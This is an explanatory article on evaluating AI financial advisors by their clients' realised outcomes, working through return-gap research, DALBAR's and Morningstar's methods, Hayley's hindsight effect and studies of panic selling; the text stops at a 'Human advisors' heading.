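# Judging AI financial advisors by what happens to their clients

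## Two ways to judge financial advice

An AI financial advisor is software that recommends what people should do with their money or manages it for them. Automated portfolio services have done this since around 2010, and many more people have asked chatbots about money since ChatGPT was released in late 2022. Two common ways to judge any advisor, human or machine, are to ask whether the advice was right and to look at how the client is doing some years later.

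The two ways of judging advice can lead to opposite verdicts. Suppose an advisor tells a client to keep $10,000 for decades in a diversified fund, which holds shares in thousands of companies. Share prices then crash by 30%. The client panics and sells for $7,000, waits until the worst seems over, and buys back in when the fund has climbed to 90% of its old price. When the fund returns to its old price, the client has about $7,780 instead of the $10,000 they would have had by following the advice. The recommendation would be correct by the standards of most textbooks, but the client is 22% poorer.

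*Recommendation accuracy* means how well advice matches a reference answer, regardless of what the client then does. The reference might be the key to a licensing exam, an expert's choice or a model portfolio (a ready-made mix of investments for a given type of client). This measure is convenient because a company can apply it before anyone acts on the advice. *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a benchmark of this kind. OpenAI worked with more than 50 finance professionals to grade ChatGPT on hard personal finance tasks. It combined ratings of quality and accuracy into a score out of 100, which does not reflect what later happens to users' savings. GPT-5.5 Thinking, the product's default model, scored 79, and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 82.5.

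Accuracy also depends on who writes the reference answer. InvestmentNews' *AI told this client when to retire. Mission Wealth's advisors disagreed* (2026) has an example from Dannell Stuart, president of the American advisory firm Mission Wealth. A client asked an AI tool whether to sell a security after its price dropped. The firm's advisor recommended buying more, partly because it was "on sale". Many financial economists would mark the advisor's answer wrong too, and tell the client to hold fewer individual securities.

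*Realised outcome* means what happened to the client's money after the advice, including the effects of the client's own trades, fees and taxes. The $7,780 is a realised outcome. *Realised welfare* means how well off the client turned out to be, counting spending over time, risk borne and peace of mind as well as wealth. A retiree who dies at 90 with a large untouched account has a very good realised outcome, but may have spent twenty-five years going without things they could afford. The client who lost $2,220 by selling in the crash did gain some peace of mind from not watching the market for some months, though few people would think it worth the money.

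Advice can be judged *ex ante*, using only what the advisor could have known when giving it, or *ex post*, using what happened afterwards. Telling a retired client to put everything into one company's shares is bad advice ex ante, even if the shares then triple and the advice looks brilliant ex post. Advisors' legal duties mostly apply the ex ante test. Client outcomes are an ex post measure, so they partly reflect luck. For example, a poor decade for shares makes every advisor who recommended them look bad.

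It is less clear whether an advisor is responsible for the client's own behaviour. A crash is bad luck, but an advisor may be able to foresee how a particular client will react to one. If the advisor in the example had reason to expect a panicked sale, a fund with fewer shares and more bonds might have been the better recommendation, even judged by what the advisor knew at the time. It would have grown more slowly in good years, but it might have fallen 15% instead of 30%, and the client might not have sold. On this view, a recommendation has to take the client's temperament into account. The opposing view is that an advisor's job is to state the right plan, and that a client who abandons it is responsible for the result. Anyone who tests an AI advisor has to choose between these views, if only by deciding when to stop measuring.

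### Total return and dollar-weighted return

The return a fund advertises can differ from what its clients earned. A fund's *total return* is the return on a lump sum invested at the start of a period and left there. The *dollar-weighted return* also reflects when clients put money in and took it out. It is the internal rate of return, the constant yearly rate a savings account would have to pay on the same deposits and withdrawals, made on the same dates, to finish with the same balance. Morningstar, a company that researches and rates funds, calls it "investor return".

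The two ways of judging advice can give different results. Suppose a client puts $100 into a fund that gains 20% in the first year, bringing the account to $120. The client then adds another $100, and the fund gains 5% in the second year, so the $220 grows to $231.

The total return does not depend on the second deposit. A dollar that stayed in the fund for both years grew by a factor of 1.20 × 1.05 = 1.26. The square root of 1.26 is about 1.122, so the total return is 12.2% a year.

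For the dollar-weighted return, the first $100 was in the fund for two years and the second $100 for one, so the rate r has to satisfy

100(1 + r)² + 100(1 + r) = 231.

Writing x for 1 + r and dividing by 100 gives x² + x − 2.31 = 0. The positive solution is x = (−1 + √10.24) / 2 = 1.10, so r is 10.0%. To check, at 10% a year the first deposit grows to $121 and the second to $110, for a total of $231. The fund made 12.2% a year and its client made 10.0%, because the client had more money in the fund during the weaker year. The difference, a little over two percentage points here, is the *return gap*. Researchers disagree about how much of real investors' return gap comes from bad timing.

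### Three kinds of AI advisor

An advisor can prevent a bad trade only if it manages the client's account rather than just giving advice. AI products differ a good deal in this respect.

A *robo-advisor* is a service that uses fixed rules to choose, and often manage, a portfolio based on a client's answers to a questionnaire. Betterment and Wealthfront are well-known American examples. *Robo-Advisors Beyond Automation* (Feng, Li and Liu, 2025) describes the usual sequence. The client answers questions about their goals, how long they can keep the money invested and how much risk they will tolerate. The service uses the answers to build a portfolio, typically with modern portfolio theory, a mathematical method for finding the mix of assets with the highest expected return at a given level of risk. It then monitors the market and rebalances the portfolio by selling some of the assets that have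 grown past their target share and buying more of those that have fallen below it. Some services also sell losing holdings to cut the client's tax bill.

Feng and colleagues note that robo-advisors manage portfolios but leave out most of what a human planner does about retirement or estates, and that their portfolios often favour funds from the company that runs the service. Within the portfolio, though, robo-advisors have considerable control. When share prices crash, the rebalancing rule buys shares regardless of how the client feels. The client can still withdraw all the money, or redo the questionnaire and report less appetite for risk.

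An *LLM advisor* is a large language model, the type of AI system behind ChatGPT, that gives financial advice in conversation. Most were not built for that purpose. *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) points out that, unlike robo-advisors, general-purpose models have not been optimised to improve household financial decisions, so one might worry that a chatbot would validate a user's biases to keep the user engaged. But an LLM advisor will answer almost any financial question, from credit card debt to whether someone can afford to retire.

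In 2026 the large AI companies began connecting these chatbots to people's accounts. OpenAI released a preview to American subscribers on its Pro plan on May 15 and extended it to the cheaper Plus plan in June. With the user's permission, ChatGPT can read balances, transactions, investments and debts, but it cannot change anything. Google's Gemini can analyse spending through Google Wallet, according to Keverenge's *Anthropic rolls out Claude Personal Finance with spending analysis and bill tracking* (2026). Anthropic was last, announcing a beta version for paying US users in November in *Introducing Personal Finance in Claude* (2026). Claude's access is also read-only, and Anthropic says it did not design the feature to give investment advice. The company's examples are about where the month's money went and how much will be left before payday.

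ChatGPT and Claude can only argue against a panicked sale, and only if the client mentions it before selling through a brokerage app. This may change slightly, since OpenAI says it wants to move from answering questions to helping users act, for instance by letting them apply for a credit card inside ChatGPT through the tax-software company Intuit.

Agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks with little supervision, can also place trades. In May 2026 Robinhood, an American brokerage popular with small investors, let customers connect their own agents to its platform. According to InvestmentNews' *Robinhood just made a bold move into AI-powered trading* (2026), these agents could buy and sell shares without the customer approving each order. That version suited technical users, and in late September the company began offering a ready-made agent to all of its roughly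 29 million customers.

*Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) describes a demonstration in which the customer names the agent, chooses an OpenAI or Anthropic model to run it, and types instructions in plain English. An instruction can be a single trade, such as "Buy $200 of Ford stock", or a "Loop", a standing order to check the market every morning and trade when certain conditions hold. More than 150,000 customers had already opened accounts for agents through the earlier tool. The brokerages eToro and Public and the crypto exchange Coinbase also let customers connect their own agents, but Roberts found no other brokerage offering a non-technical version at this scale.

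Robinhood gives the agent a separate account, lets the customer cap the size of its trades and offers an optional approval step before each one. For the May version, Robinhood (2026) also listed order previews and a way to disable an agent instantly. These controls protect customers from their agents but do much less to protect them from their own bad decisions. If a customer orders the agent to sell everything on the worst day of a crash, it will presumably do so quickly. A customer could also set up a Loop that rebalances a diversified portfolio and then ignore it, in which case the agent would work much like a robo-advisor, but Robinhood is pitching the service to active traders. Robinhood also plans to charge customers for the computing that their agents use, after a free period for the cheapest model, and those charges will reduce the realised outcome like any other fee.

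### How many people use AI for financial guidance

Published figures range from 18% to about half of adults, and some are higher. The 18% comes from a poll that Gallup conducted in spring 2026 with Edward Jones, a firm that sells the services of human advisors. Kemp's report, *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance*, gives it as a share of the adults who had sought financial guidance from any source in the past year, though news outlets, including InvestmentNews, have sometimes reported it as a share of all US adults. About three-quarters of Americans had sought guidance, so the share of all adults is more like 13% or 14%.

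JD Power's *As More U.S. Consumers Struggle with Rising Prices* reported that, in a July 2025 survey of 4,000 American consumers, 51% had used AI for money matters in the previous three months. A later JD Power study (2026) put the figure at 53% of customers. In Britain, a Lloyds Banking Group survey found that 56% of adults had done so within a year, according to TechRepublic's *Brits Bank on AI* (2025). Choukhmane and colleagues rely on the Lloyds survey and the 2025 JD Power survey for their statement that around half of adults in both countries use these tools for financial guidance.

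Most of the gap between 14% and 51% probably comes from the wording of the questions. JD Power asked whether people had used an AI tool "to get financial advice or information", which includes anyone who asked a chatbot what a credit score is. Lloyds counted budgeting, saving and looking up information about money. *TD Bank survey* (McDonald, 2026) reports that the bank found more than half of consumers using AI for "personal financial management", which is also broad. Gallup asked about sources of guidance, with AI tools as one option alongside family, advisors and the respondent's own internet research. Internet research drew 73%, and some people who had asked ChatGPT a question seem likely to have counted that as internet research.

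The period each survey covered also matters, but it doesn't explain why Gallup found fewer users than JD Power. Gallup asked about a whole year and JD Power about three months, so Gallup should have found more. Gallup also asked later, after AI use had more time to grow. The period would make a bigger difference among surveys with similar wording.

SoFi's *AI investing survey 2026* (2026) found that 75% of investors use AI for decisions, but that figure doesn't cover people who don't invest, and SoFi is itself an online finance company. OpenAI reports that more than 200 million people a month ask ChatGPT about budgets, investments and financial plans, but this is a count of one company's users, not a share of any population. Overall, the evidence suggests that about half of American adults have recently asked an AI something about money, and that perhaps one in seven would describe it as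 a place they go for guidance.

People often ask AI financial advisors about topics other than investing. In the 2025 JD Power survey, the most common topics were saving strategies (45%) and credit scores or credit cards (41%), compared with 36% for the stock market.

Kemp reports that 3% of American adults have a great deal of confidence in AI's financial expertise and no more than three in ten have at least some, against 79% for human advisors. Morga (2026), in *Some US adults are using AI for financial guidance*, notes that about a quarter of Gen Z and millennial adults who sought guidance had used AI, compared with 7% of baby boomers. Of those seeking guidance, 14% of Gen Z consulted a human advisor, compared with 55% of baby boomers. Many of the younger AI users therefore probably have no professional to call when the market falls.

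## Evidence from fund flows: do investors earn less than their funds?

Clients who get good advice can still do badly if they trade at the wrong moments, so it matters how much their trading usually costs them. Researchers rarely see individual accounts, but they can use each fund's size and return to work out how much investors added or withdrew each month. Most estimates of the return gap, which is how much less investors earn than their funds, come from these figures. The estimates range from slightly below zero to more than five percentage points a year, and since 2014 several finance researchers have argued that most of the gap isn't a loss.

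### The first estimates

In 2007 the accounting professor Ilia Dichev treated the whole stock market as one fund. Investors put money into it when companies issue new shares, and take money out when companies pay dividends or buy shares back. Dichev found a return gap of 1.3 percentage points a year for shares on the NYSE and AMEX, two American exchanges, between 1926 and 2002. For NASDAQ, an exchange with many technology companies, the gap was 5.3 points a year between 1973 and 2002. Dichev attributed both gaps to investors' bad timing.

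Geoffrey Friesen and Travis Sapp, also in 2007, made the same calculation for mutual funds. According to Padmanabhan, Panis and Tardiff (2017), in *The Ability of Investors to Time Purchases and Sales of Mutual Funds*, Friesen and Sapp took 7,125 US equity funds from 1991 to 2004, calculated each fund's total and dollar-weighted returns, and averaged the differences. The average gap was 0.13 points a month, or 1.56 a year. It was 0.16 points a month for "load" funds, which charge a commission and which brokers usually sell, and 0.08 for funds without one. When Padmanabhan and colleagues added data up to 2016, the average gap seemed to have narrowed. But investors in load funds that held US shares still had a gap 1.12 points a year wider than everyone else's, so if the gap measures mistakes, having a broker did not prevent them.

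Aneel Keswani and David Stolin soon showed that Dichev's result depends heavily on the dates. *Hindsight Effects in Dollar-Weighted Returns* (Hayley, 2014) compares the two sets of figures. For the NYSE and AMEX, Keswani and Stolin found that investors trailed buy-and-hold by 1.8 points a year from 1926 to 1951, but beat it by 0.2 points a year from 1951 to 1977 and by 0.3 points from 1977 to 2002. Adding four more years of data cut the NASDAQ gap from 5.3 points to 2.9. If investors had a fixed habit of buying high and selling low, one would expect it to have reduced their NYSE and AMEX returns after 1951 too.

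### Morningstar's 1.2 points

Morningstar publishes the best-known estimate and updates it every year. *Mind the Gap 2026* (Ptak, 2026) covers 22,859 American mutual funds and exchange-traded funds (ETFs, which people buy and sell like shares) over the ten years to the end of 2025. It treats all the funds as a single account and uses the account's opening balance, monthly net deposits or withdrawals, and closing balance to calculate a dollar-weighted return of 8.7% a year. The funds' combined total return, weighted by their opening balances, was 9.9% a year, so the gap is 1.2 percentage points.

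The pool includes funds that closed or merged during the decade, which avoids counting only the survivors. It excludes funds that opened after the decade began, so when a client moves money from an old fund to a newly launched one, it looks the same as a withdrawal.

This affects how to read the study's $3.8 trillion timing figure. The funds held about $13.6 trillion at the start of 2016 and would have grown to nearly $35 trillion with no money added or withdrawn. They actually held $29.7 trillion at the end. Net withdrawals account for about $1.4 trillion of the shortfall, and Ptak attributes around $3.8 trillion to timing. Institutional Investor's *Returns Gap Shows Investors Can't Stop Chasing Performance* presented the timing figure as a loss of nearly $4 trillion from poorly timed trades. But suppose someone took $10,000 out of a stock fund in 2016 to help buy a house. The fund is missing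 the $10,000 and also the roughly $15,000 it would have earned by 2025. That $15,000 counts toward the timing figure even if the house was an excellent purchase.

The gap varies a good deal by type of fund:

| Type of fund | Dollar-weighted return (% a year) | Total return (% a year) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| US stocks | 12.8 | 13.3 | 0.4 |
| Allocation (a ready-made mix of stocks and bonds) | 7.8 | 8.4 | 0.7 |
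| Taxable bonds | 1.9 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| International stocks | 7.8 | 8.9 | 1.1 |
| Municipal bonds | 1.1 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| Single sectors, such as technology | 9.4 | 10.6 | 1.2 |
| Alternative strategies | 2.6 | 4.1 | 1.6 |
| All funds | 8.7 | 9.9 | 1.2 |

(Some gaps differ slightly from the subtraction because of rounding.)

US stock funds are by far the largest group, and their investors earned almost as much as the funds did. In the "large blend" category, which includes funds that track the whole US market, the average dollar earned 14.0% a year, the same as the funds. The gap for sector funds has also been unstable, falling from 4.4 percentage points for the decade ending in 2022 to 1.2 for the decade ending in 2025.

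If the gaps in the table are weighted by the money in each type of fund at the start, they average only about 0.8 points. Much of the other 0.4 probably came from money moving between types. Over the decade, one of the best ever for stocks, investors took about $1.55 trillion out of US stock funds and put $1.45 trillion into taxable-bond funds. Some may have feared a crash, but others were approaching retirement, or rebalancing because stocks had grown to a larger part of their portfolio than they had planned. Moving money from stocks to bonds in those situations is standard textbook advice, and following it widens the gap in a decade when stocks do well.

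Ptak also looked at some newer products, including buffer ETFs, which use derivatives to keep an investor's return within a set range over a fixed period. Investors in these funds did better than the funds themselves over both three and five years. One reason was that they tended to buy in the month when a new period began, which made their behaviour more like buy-and-hold. Another was luck, as investors in the "July" buffer funds made many of their purchases in July 2022, just after most of that year's losses.

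Investors in bitcoin ETFs did much worse. From the launch of the first funds in January 2024 to June 2026, the ETFs returned 8.5% a year, but the average dollar in them lost 5.8% a year. Investors put in the most money after bitcoin had risen steeply, in early 2024 and again in the first half of 2025, and then withdrew money as the price fell. Because the 5.8% loss is a dollar-weighted return, it means that investors as a group got back less than they put in. The end date matters here too. Six months earlier, the average dollar had gained about 22% a year, but it already trailed the ETFs by nearly 14 points.

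### Why DALBAR's gap is so much larger, and why it shrank

DALBAR, a research firm whose reports financial advisors buy and hand to clients, has published its own estimate of this gap since 1994. According to DALBAR's *Investors Missed the Best of 2024's Market Gains* (2025), the average equity investor earned 16.54% in 2024, while the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, returned 25.02%. DALBAR blamed the 8.48-point difference on investors' behaviour. For 2025, DALBAR (2026) reported that the average equity investor earned 17.16% and the index returned 17.88%, a gap of 0.72 points. Investors' behaviour can hardly have improved that much in a year, and DALBAR noted unusually heavy selling in 2025, with a record rate of withdrawals in July.

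The simpler explanation is DALBAR's choice of benchmark. Morningstar compares the average dollar with the funds it was in, while DALBAR compares its average equity investor with the S&P 500, even though that investor, as *Quantitative Analysis of Investor Behavior* (2023) defines the term, holds every kind of equity fund, including foreign and emerging-market ones. Someone who bought a European fund and held it without trading would show a gap in any year when large American companies did better. In 2025, according to Dimensional's *Market Review 2025*, international stocks returned nearly 32%, against almost 18% for the S&P 500. That difference probably accounts for most of the improvement.

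DALBAR's monthly figures support this explanation. *QAIB Monthly* lists the average equity investor's return for each month of 2024. Compounding the twelve returns gives 16.6%, which is what someone would have earned by holding the same mix of funds as the average investor all year, with no deposits or withdrawals. DALBAR reports almost the same return, 16.54%, for investors with their deposits and withdrawals included. So moving money in and out from month to month cost next to nothing in 2024. The 8.48 points came almost entirely from which funds people held and what those funds charged.

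DALBAR's arithmetic is also flawed over longer periods. It adds up investors' gains in dollars, divides by all the money they put in, and converts the result to a yearly rate. This treats every deposit as if it had been invested from the first day. The economist Michael Edesess gives an example in Advisor Perspectives' *Investors Do Not Underperform their Investments* (2017). An investor puts $1,000 into a fund that gains 20% in a year, then adds another $1,000 and gains 20% again the next year. Every dollar has earned 20% a year, but the gains of $640 are 32% of the $2,000 deposited, which DALBAR's formula turns into 14.9% a year. For the client in the earlier two-year example, who made $31 on deposits of $200, the formula gives 7.5% a year, although the dollar-weighted return was 10.0%.

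Edesess built on work by Wade Pfau, a professor of retirement income, who had inferred DALBAR's formula from its published results. Pfau's *Are we calculating investor underperformance in the right way?* argues that the method's results mostly reflect people not having the cash to invest earlier. DALBAR's chief executive, Louis Harvey, replied to Edesess that there was no error and that the firm uses the actual balances in investors' accounts. He also listed eleven reasons why investors trail an index, including sales charges, trading costs and money held in cash. Many of these costs are real, but they are not bad timing, and Harvey did not explain in his reply how a steady 20% becomes 14.9%.

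### Money that arrives after a good year

Morningstar's method avoids both problems, but Simon Hayley, a finance researcher at Cass Business School in London, identified another that affects every return gap, including Dichev's and Friesen and Sapp's. A dollar-weighted return can fall below the total return because investors add money *before* poor returns, which makes them poorer. It can also fall below the total return because they add money *after* good returns, even if later returns are normal. This second cause, the *hindsight effect*, does not change investors' expected wealth.

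Hayley illustrates this with a coin game. A player stakes $1 on two tosses, and each toss adds 10% to the money or takes 10% away, with equal probability. The player's expected final wealth is $1.00. If the player instead stops whenever the first toss is a win, expected final wealth is still $1.00, because the skipped toss was fair. But the average internal rate of return across the four possible outcomes rises from -0.25% to 2.4%, because quitting after one win gives the same 10% rate of return as winning both tosses.

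Most investors do the opposite and add money after a win. The last column below extends Hayley's game to a player who doubles the amount at stake after winning the first toss.

| Outcome | Play both tosses | Quit after a win | Double the stake after a win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win, win | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Win, lose | -0.5% | 10% | -3.9% |
| Lose, win | -0.5% | -0.5% | -0.5% |
| Lose, lose | -10% | -10% | -10% |
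| Average internal rate of return | -0.25% | 2.4% | -1.1% |
| Expected profit | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The player who doubles up has an average return almost a full point below that of the player who simply plays both tosses, even though the extra money was bet on a fair coin and broke even on average. A researcher who saw only the returns might wrongly conclude that the player who doubled up had terrible timing.

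The reason lies in how an internal rate of return treats different periods. Hayley uses a formula that writes the dollar-weighted return R as a weighted average of the returns r₁, r₂ and so on in each period:

R = (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … ), where wₜ = Kₜ₋₁ / (1 + R)ᵗ⁻¹.

Here Kₜ₋₁ is the amount in the account at the start of period t, including any money just added. Each period is weighted by that amount, discounted at R.

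In the two-year example, the client had $100 in the fund for the first year, when it gained 20%, and $220 for the second, when it gained 5%. The weights are 100 and 220/1.10 = 200, so the second year counts twice as much as the first, and the weighted average is (20% + 2 × 5%) / 3 = 10%. Without the second $100, the two years would have counted almost equally. The deposit reduced the weight of the first year, even though the client had already earned the full 20% on everything invested then.

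The first $100 grew to $126, as it would have done without the second deposit, and the second $100 grew to $105. Adding the second $100 made the client $5 richer than keeping it as cash, so it was a mistake only if some other use of the money would have been better. If the money came out of that year's wages, the client could not have invested it any earlier. If it had been sitting in a current account since the beginning, the client's mistake was waiting a year rather than buying after a rise, and the wait cost them $20 of first-year growth and the return on that growth.

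To separate the two effects, Hayley first assumes that the return is the same in every period and that nobody adds or withdraws money. Hayley then replaces these assumptions with the actual figures one at a time, starting with the first period's return, then that period's deposits or withdrawals, then the second period's return, and so on, and recalculates the dollar-weighted return after each step. When a deposit or withdrawal is entered, the calculation does not yet include any actual figures from later periods, so any change must come from giving past returns more or less weight. These changes add up to the hindsight effect. The changes from entering returns add up to the timing effect, which shows whether there was more money in the market before good periods or before bad ones.

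The two-year example shows why the assumed return matters. Suppose it is 5%. Entering the first year's 20% return gives a dollar-weighted return of 12.2%, and entering the $100 deposit lowers it to 10.0%. Entering the second year's return changes nothing, because it was 5%, as assumed. The whole gap appears when the deposit is entered, so all of it is hindsight effect. If the assumed return is instead 12.2%, the fund's average over both years, the hindsight effect is about 1.15 points of the gap and timing is about 1.10. The client has the same $231 in both cases, but the split depends on whether 5% was a normal second year or a disappointing one, which two years of data cannot settle.

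Hayley applied the procedure to Dichev's data for the NYSE and AMEX and attributed 0.95 points a year to the hindsight effect and only 0.21 to bad timing. (The two do not add up exactly to the gap, because Hayley converts them from monthly to yearly rates.) The hindsight effect remained large for any assumed average return from 8% to 11%. Returns also happened to trend upwards over those 77 years, so money that left the market early looks badly timed, although nobody could have foreseen the trend. After Hayley corrected for this in six ways, the timing effect ranged from a loss of 0.12 points to a gain of 0.04.

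NASDAQ is the important exception. Hayley attributed 4.0 points of its gap of more than five points to timing and only 1.0 to hindsight. Investors did time their purchases badly, adding money equal to 8.6% of the exchange's total value in 1999 and 13.7% in 2000, just before the dot-com crash. Extending the data to 2006 reduced the timing effect to 1.8 points, partly because a flow near the end of a period disproportionately affects the dollar-weighted return. Hayley also doubts that a single crash is good evidence of what timing usually costs. But the NASDAQ result shows that the method can detect bad timing.

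Friesen and Sapp's own results fit this account. They simulated investors who reacted to past returns, and the simulation that came closest to the real gap was one in which investors withdrew money after poor returns but did not respond to good ones. As Hayley points out, Friesen and Sapp drew the simulated returns at random. A gap therefore appeared even though no simulated investor could have had systematically bad timing.

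### From 1.2 points to 0.10

Hayley's 2014 paper dealt with whole stock markets. *Bad Timing Does Not Cost Investors 15% of Their Funds' Returns* (Fulkerson, Jordan and colleagues, 2026) tests Morningstar's study directly, using the same sample as its 2025 edition. That edition covers 2015 to 2024 and also has a gap of 1.2 points, or about 15% of the funds' total return. Riley, one of the four researchers, explains in *Do Investors Really Lose 15% of Fund Returns to Bad Timing?* (2026) that they separated the part of the gap due to investors buying before poor returns from the part due to money coming in after good ones. The first part, the actual cost of bad timing, was 0.10 points a year.

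If bad timing costs the average client 1.2 percentage points a year, the loss on $10,000 growing at about 8% a year is roughly $2,300 over ten years, and an advisor who prevented it would be very valuable. If bad timing costs only 0.10 points, the loss is about $200, and the client could save as much by choosing a slightly cheaper fund.

The estimate is also low for 2013 to 2022, a period for which Morningstar reported a gap of 1.7 points. CXO Advisory's *Don't Mind the Gap?* summarises a 2024 draft in which the same four researchers amended the calculation and reduced the gap to 0.08 points, of which 0.03 came from timing.

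It does depend on a judgement about what returns investors should have expected, as the two-year example did. *Further Biases in Using Dollar-Weighted Returns to Infer Investment Timing Effects* (Hayley, 2018) shows that the obvious choice, a fund's own average over the period, makes investors look worse than they were. If the early returns were above that average, the later ones must be below it. Investors who add money after good returns will then seem to have bought before bad ones, even if the returns were random. Hayley calculates that this makes about a third of a pure hindsight gap look like bad timing.

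The correction greatly weakens one of the main pieces of evidence on the other side. Vicente and Muñoz (2018) split a gap of 1.80 points for US equity funds into 1.09 points of hindsight and 0.71 of timing. A timing loss of 0.71 points would be substantial, but they used each fund's own average return, so the correction removes a third of the 1.80 points, or 0.60, from the timing effect. That leaves only about 0.11 points, very close to what Fulkerson and colleagues found working from Morningstar's sample.

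Morningstar has reported for years that the gap is wider in more volatile funds, and the same paper suggests a different explanation for this. If returns are random and investors add or withdraw money in proportion to the latest return, the expected gap is roughly wσ²/2. Here σ is the volatility of the fund's returns, and w is how strongly investors react. If w = 1, they add 1% of the fund's value for every point by which its return beats the average. A fund with a monthly volatility of 5% and w = 1 would have a gap of about 0.125 points a month, or 1.5 a year, without any bad timing. Doubling the volatility would quadruple the gap. Ptak finds a gap of 0.4 points for the least volatile fifth of funds and 2.1 for the most volatile, and suggests that volatility leads people to make trades that hurt them. That probably happens in some funds, but the formula predicts wider gaps in volatile funds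 even without it.

Steady saving can also produce a gap, even when the saver makes no decisions about timing. Edesess cites a calculation by Pfau for someone who put the same amount into the S&P 500 every year. Over 20-year periods within the previous 32 years, this saver's return was on average 1.81 percentage points a year below the index, only because of the order of good and bad years. In many earlier periods, the saver would have beaten the index.

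### Morningstar's position

Morningstar has become more careful about what the gap means. Its *Mind the Gap 2022* states that the shortfall "stems from poorly timed purchases and sales". As recently as October 2025, a Morningstar guest on the podcast *At The Money* said that the timing and size of cash flows had cost investors around 15% of their total returns (Ritholtz, 2025).

The 2026 study attributes the gap to "timing and magnitude" and warns against treating it as proof that individual investors are foolish. Ptak writes that investing part of every paycheck or rebalancing regularly can open a gap. An investor who buys after a rise has not lost the earlier gains, since money earns only the returns that come after it is invested. Ptak also accepts that the market as a whole can have no gap, because every seller needs a buyer, though American funds are only part of that market.

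Ptak concedes much of the critics' case in these points but does not reply to it. The study came out three months after Fulkerson and colleagues' paper, does not mention them or Hayley, and does not divide the 1.2 points into timing and hindsight. The practical advice has hardly changed: trade less, automate deposits and hold a few broad funds. That advice is sensible for other reasons, including taxes and trading costs, but the size of the gap adds little support for it.

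### What a small average can hide

Some evidence of bad timing does not rely on the return gap. NBER's *Mutual Fund Switching Lowers Investors' Returns* describes work by Andrea Frazzini and Owen Lamont, who compared individuals' moves between funds with later changes in share prices. Individuals chose so badly that their moves could help to predict future returns. The hindsight effect cannot explain this, because the test uses only price changes that came after the moves. The finding is compatible with a small average cost if most of the money in funds stays where it is and a minority of investors do most of the switching.

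A fund's flows also hide trades that cancel out. Suppose one client panics in a crash and sells $7,000 of a fund, and another client buys $7,000 of it in the same month. The fund's net flow is zero and the return gap is unaffected. When the price recovers, the first client has missed a gain and the second has made one. A thousand such pairs would leave a thousand people worse off without changing the average, and the fund's data wouldn't show whether those people were mostly beginners or close to retirement. Ptak notes that the pooled figure describes the average dollar, not the average investor, and large accounts hold most of the dollars. Riley likewise limits the finding to investors in aggregate and says that particular people or funds may still lose a meaningful amount.

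The return gap can also miss a loss, because it counts money only while the money is in the fund. Suppose a fund earns a steady 8% a year, and a client gets nervous after five years and moves everything to a savings account that pays 2%. The client's dollar-weighted return in the fund is 8%, the same as the fund's total return, so there is no gap. But after ten years, an initial $10,000 has grown to about $16,200 instead of $21,600. Edesess, who thinks that investors do not underperform their investments, also argues that even if nobody can predict prices, leaving the stock market lowers a person's expected return for as long as they stay out. Whether leaving is a mistake depends on how much risk the person wanted to bear.

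## Evidence from client accounts: panic selling, human advisors and robo-advisors

Account records show who sold, when, and whether they ever bought back, which a fund's pooled flows can't show. The studies that use these records cover several hundred thousand investors in total, though some have an author who worked for the firm concerned. They show that few people sell everything in a crash, and that robo-advisors change clients' portfolios a great deal. It is much less clear whether advice makes clients richer, mainly because people choose whether to take it.

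### How often people panic

*When Do Investors Freak Out?* (Elkind, Kaminski and colleagues, 2022) examines 653,455 accounts held by 298,556 households at one large American brokerage from 2003 to 2015. It counts a panic sale when the value of a household's risky holdings falls by at least 90% within a month and the household's net sales come to at least 50% of the starting value. The client who sold out at $7,000 in the earlier example would qualify. The sales threshold has to be lower because a crash may wipe out a quarter of the portfolio before the household sells the rest.

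By this definition, Elkind and colleagues found that 9.0% of households made at least one panic sale in thirteen years, and four in five of those did so only once. About 0.1% of households made a panic sale in an ordinary month, compared with 0.31% in October 2008, the worst month.

Households that sell everything within a month may have reasons other than panic. The ten months with the highest rates of these sales, which include the Lehman Brothers collapse and the 2010 flash crash, account for only 4,455 of the 36,374 sales, or about one in eight. The rest came in calmer months, and some of those households were probably buying a house or moving their money to another firm. The definition also leaves out anyone who panicked but sold only half their shares. Looser thresholds yield more sales but the same general pattern.

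After 30.9% of the sales, the household had not returned to risky assets by the end of 2015. A household counted as having returned if it rebuilt its portfolio to at least half its old value and bought back at least half of what it had sold. Elkind and colleagues describe these investors as never returning, which is a little strong. A household that sold in August 2015 had only four months to return, and one that reinvested through another brokerage would look as if it had stayed out. But the sample includes only households with an account still open at the end of 2015, so it misses people who sold and closed their accounts. Of the absences that ended in a return, 58.5% lasted five months or less.

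Selling in a crash can pay if the seller gets back in. Someone who sold at the start of the financial crisis and stayed out for 15 months avoided a further 17% loss, but someone who stayed out for more than 34 months missed the rally that began in 2009. People who sold after the market reached its low in March 2009 gave up large gains, and the median seller earned nothing or lost money on whatever they held in the meantime. Nobody in 2007 knew how long the fall would last, so these results don't justify selling, but they suggest that an advisor who fails to stop a sale can still help the client a lot by getting them to buy back.

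Investors who rated their own investment knowledge as excellent were 2.1 times as common among those who panic-sold in the crisis months as in the whole sample. People with jobs in finance were 1.4 times as common. Investors over 45, married people and those with more dependents also panic-sold more often. These comparisons don't adjust for overlap between the groups, so they don't show which trait matters. They still give advisors a reason to doubt that a client who reports experience will stay calm in a crisis.

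Elkind and colleagues also trained a neural network to predict panic sales a month ahead from the household's characteristics, its trading history and recent market conditions. It identified 69.5% of the sales and correctly predicted no sale in about 81% of the cases without one. But panic sales happen in only 0.13% of household-months, so the network would raise roughly 200 false alarms for every sale it catches. An advisor could accept this if an alarm led only to a reassuring message, though nearly a fifth of all clients would get one each month.

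### Some people are persistently bad at timing

A client who sells at the wrong moment once may just be unlucky. Keppo, Shumway and Weagley studied every trade by active individual investors in Finland over almost 15 years and found that those who timed the market well or badly tended to keep doing so. According to CXO Advisory's summary of the study, they measured timing by how well each investor's monthly purchases and sales lined up with the market's later returns. The summary also reports that the best fifth of timers in 1995–2002 went on to beat the worst fifth by 9 or 10 percentage points a year in 2002–2009, and beat buy-and-hold by about 3 points a year.

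The worst fifth must therefore have trailed buy-and-hold by 6 or 7 points a year, several times Morningstar's return gap. For investors as a group, the correlation between flows and later returns was near zero (-0.01). These figures for gains and losses exclude trading costs. Costs and taxes might erase the best timers' 3-point gain, and they would deepen the worst timers' losses. An AI advisor with access to clients' past trades could look for poor timing and put most of its effort into the clients who show it.

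### Human advisors

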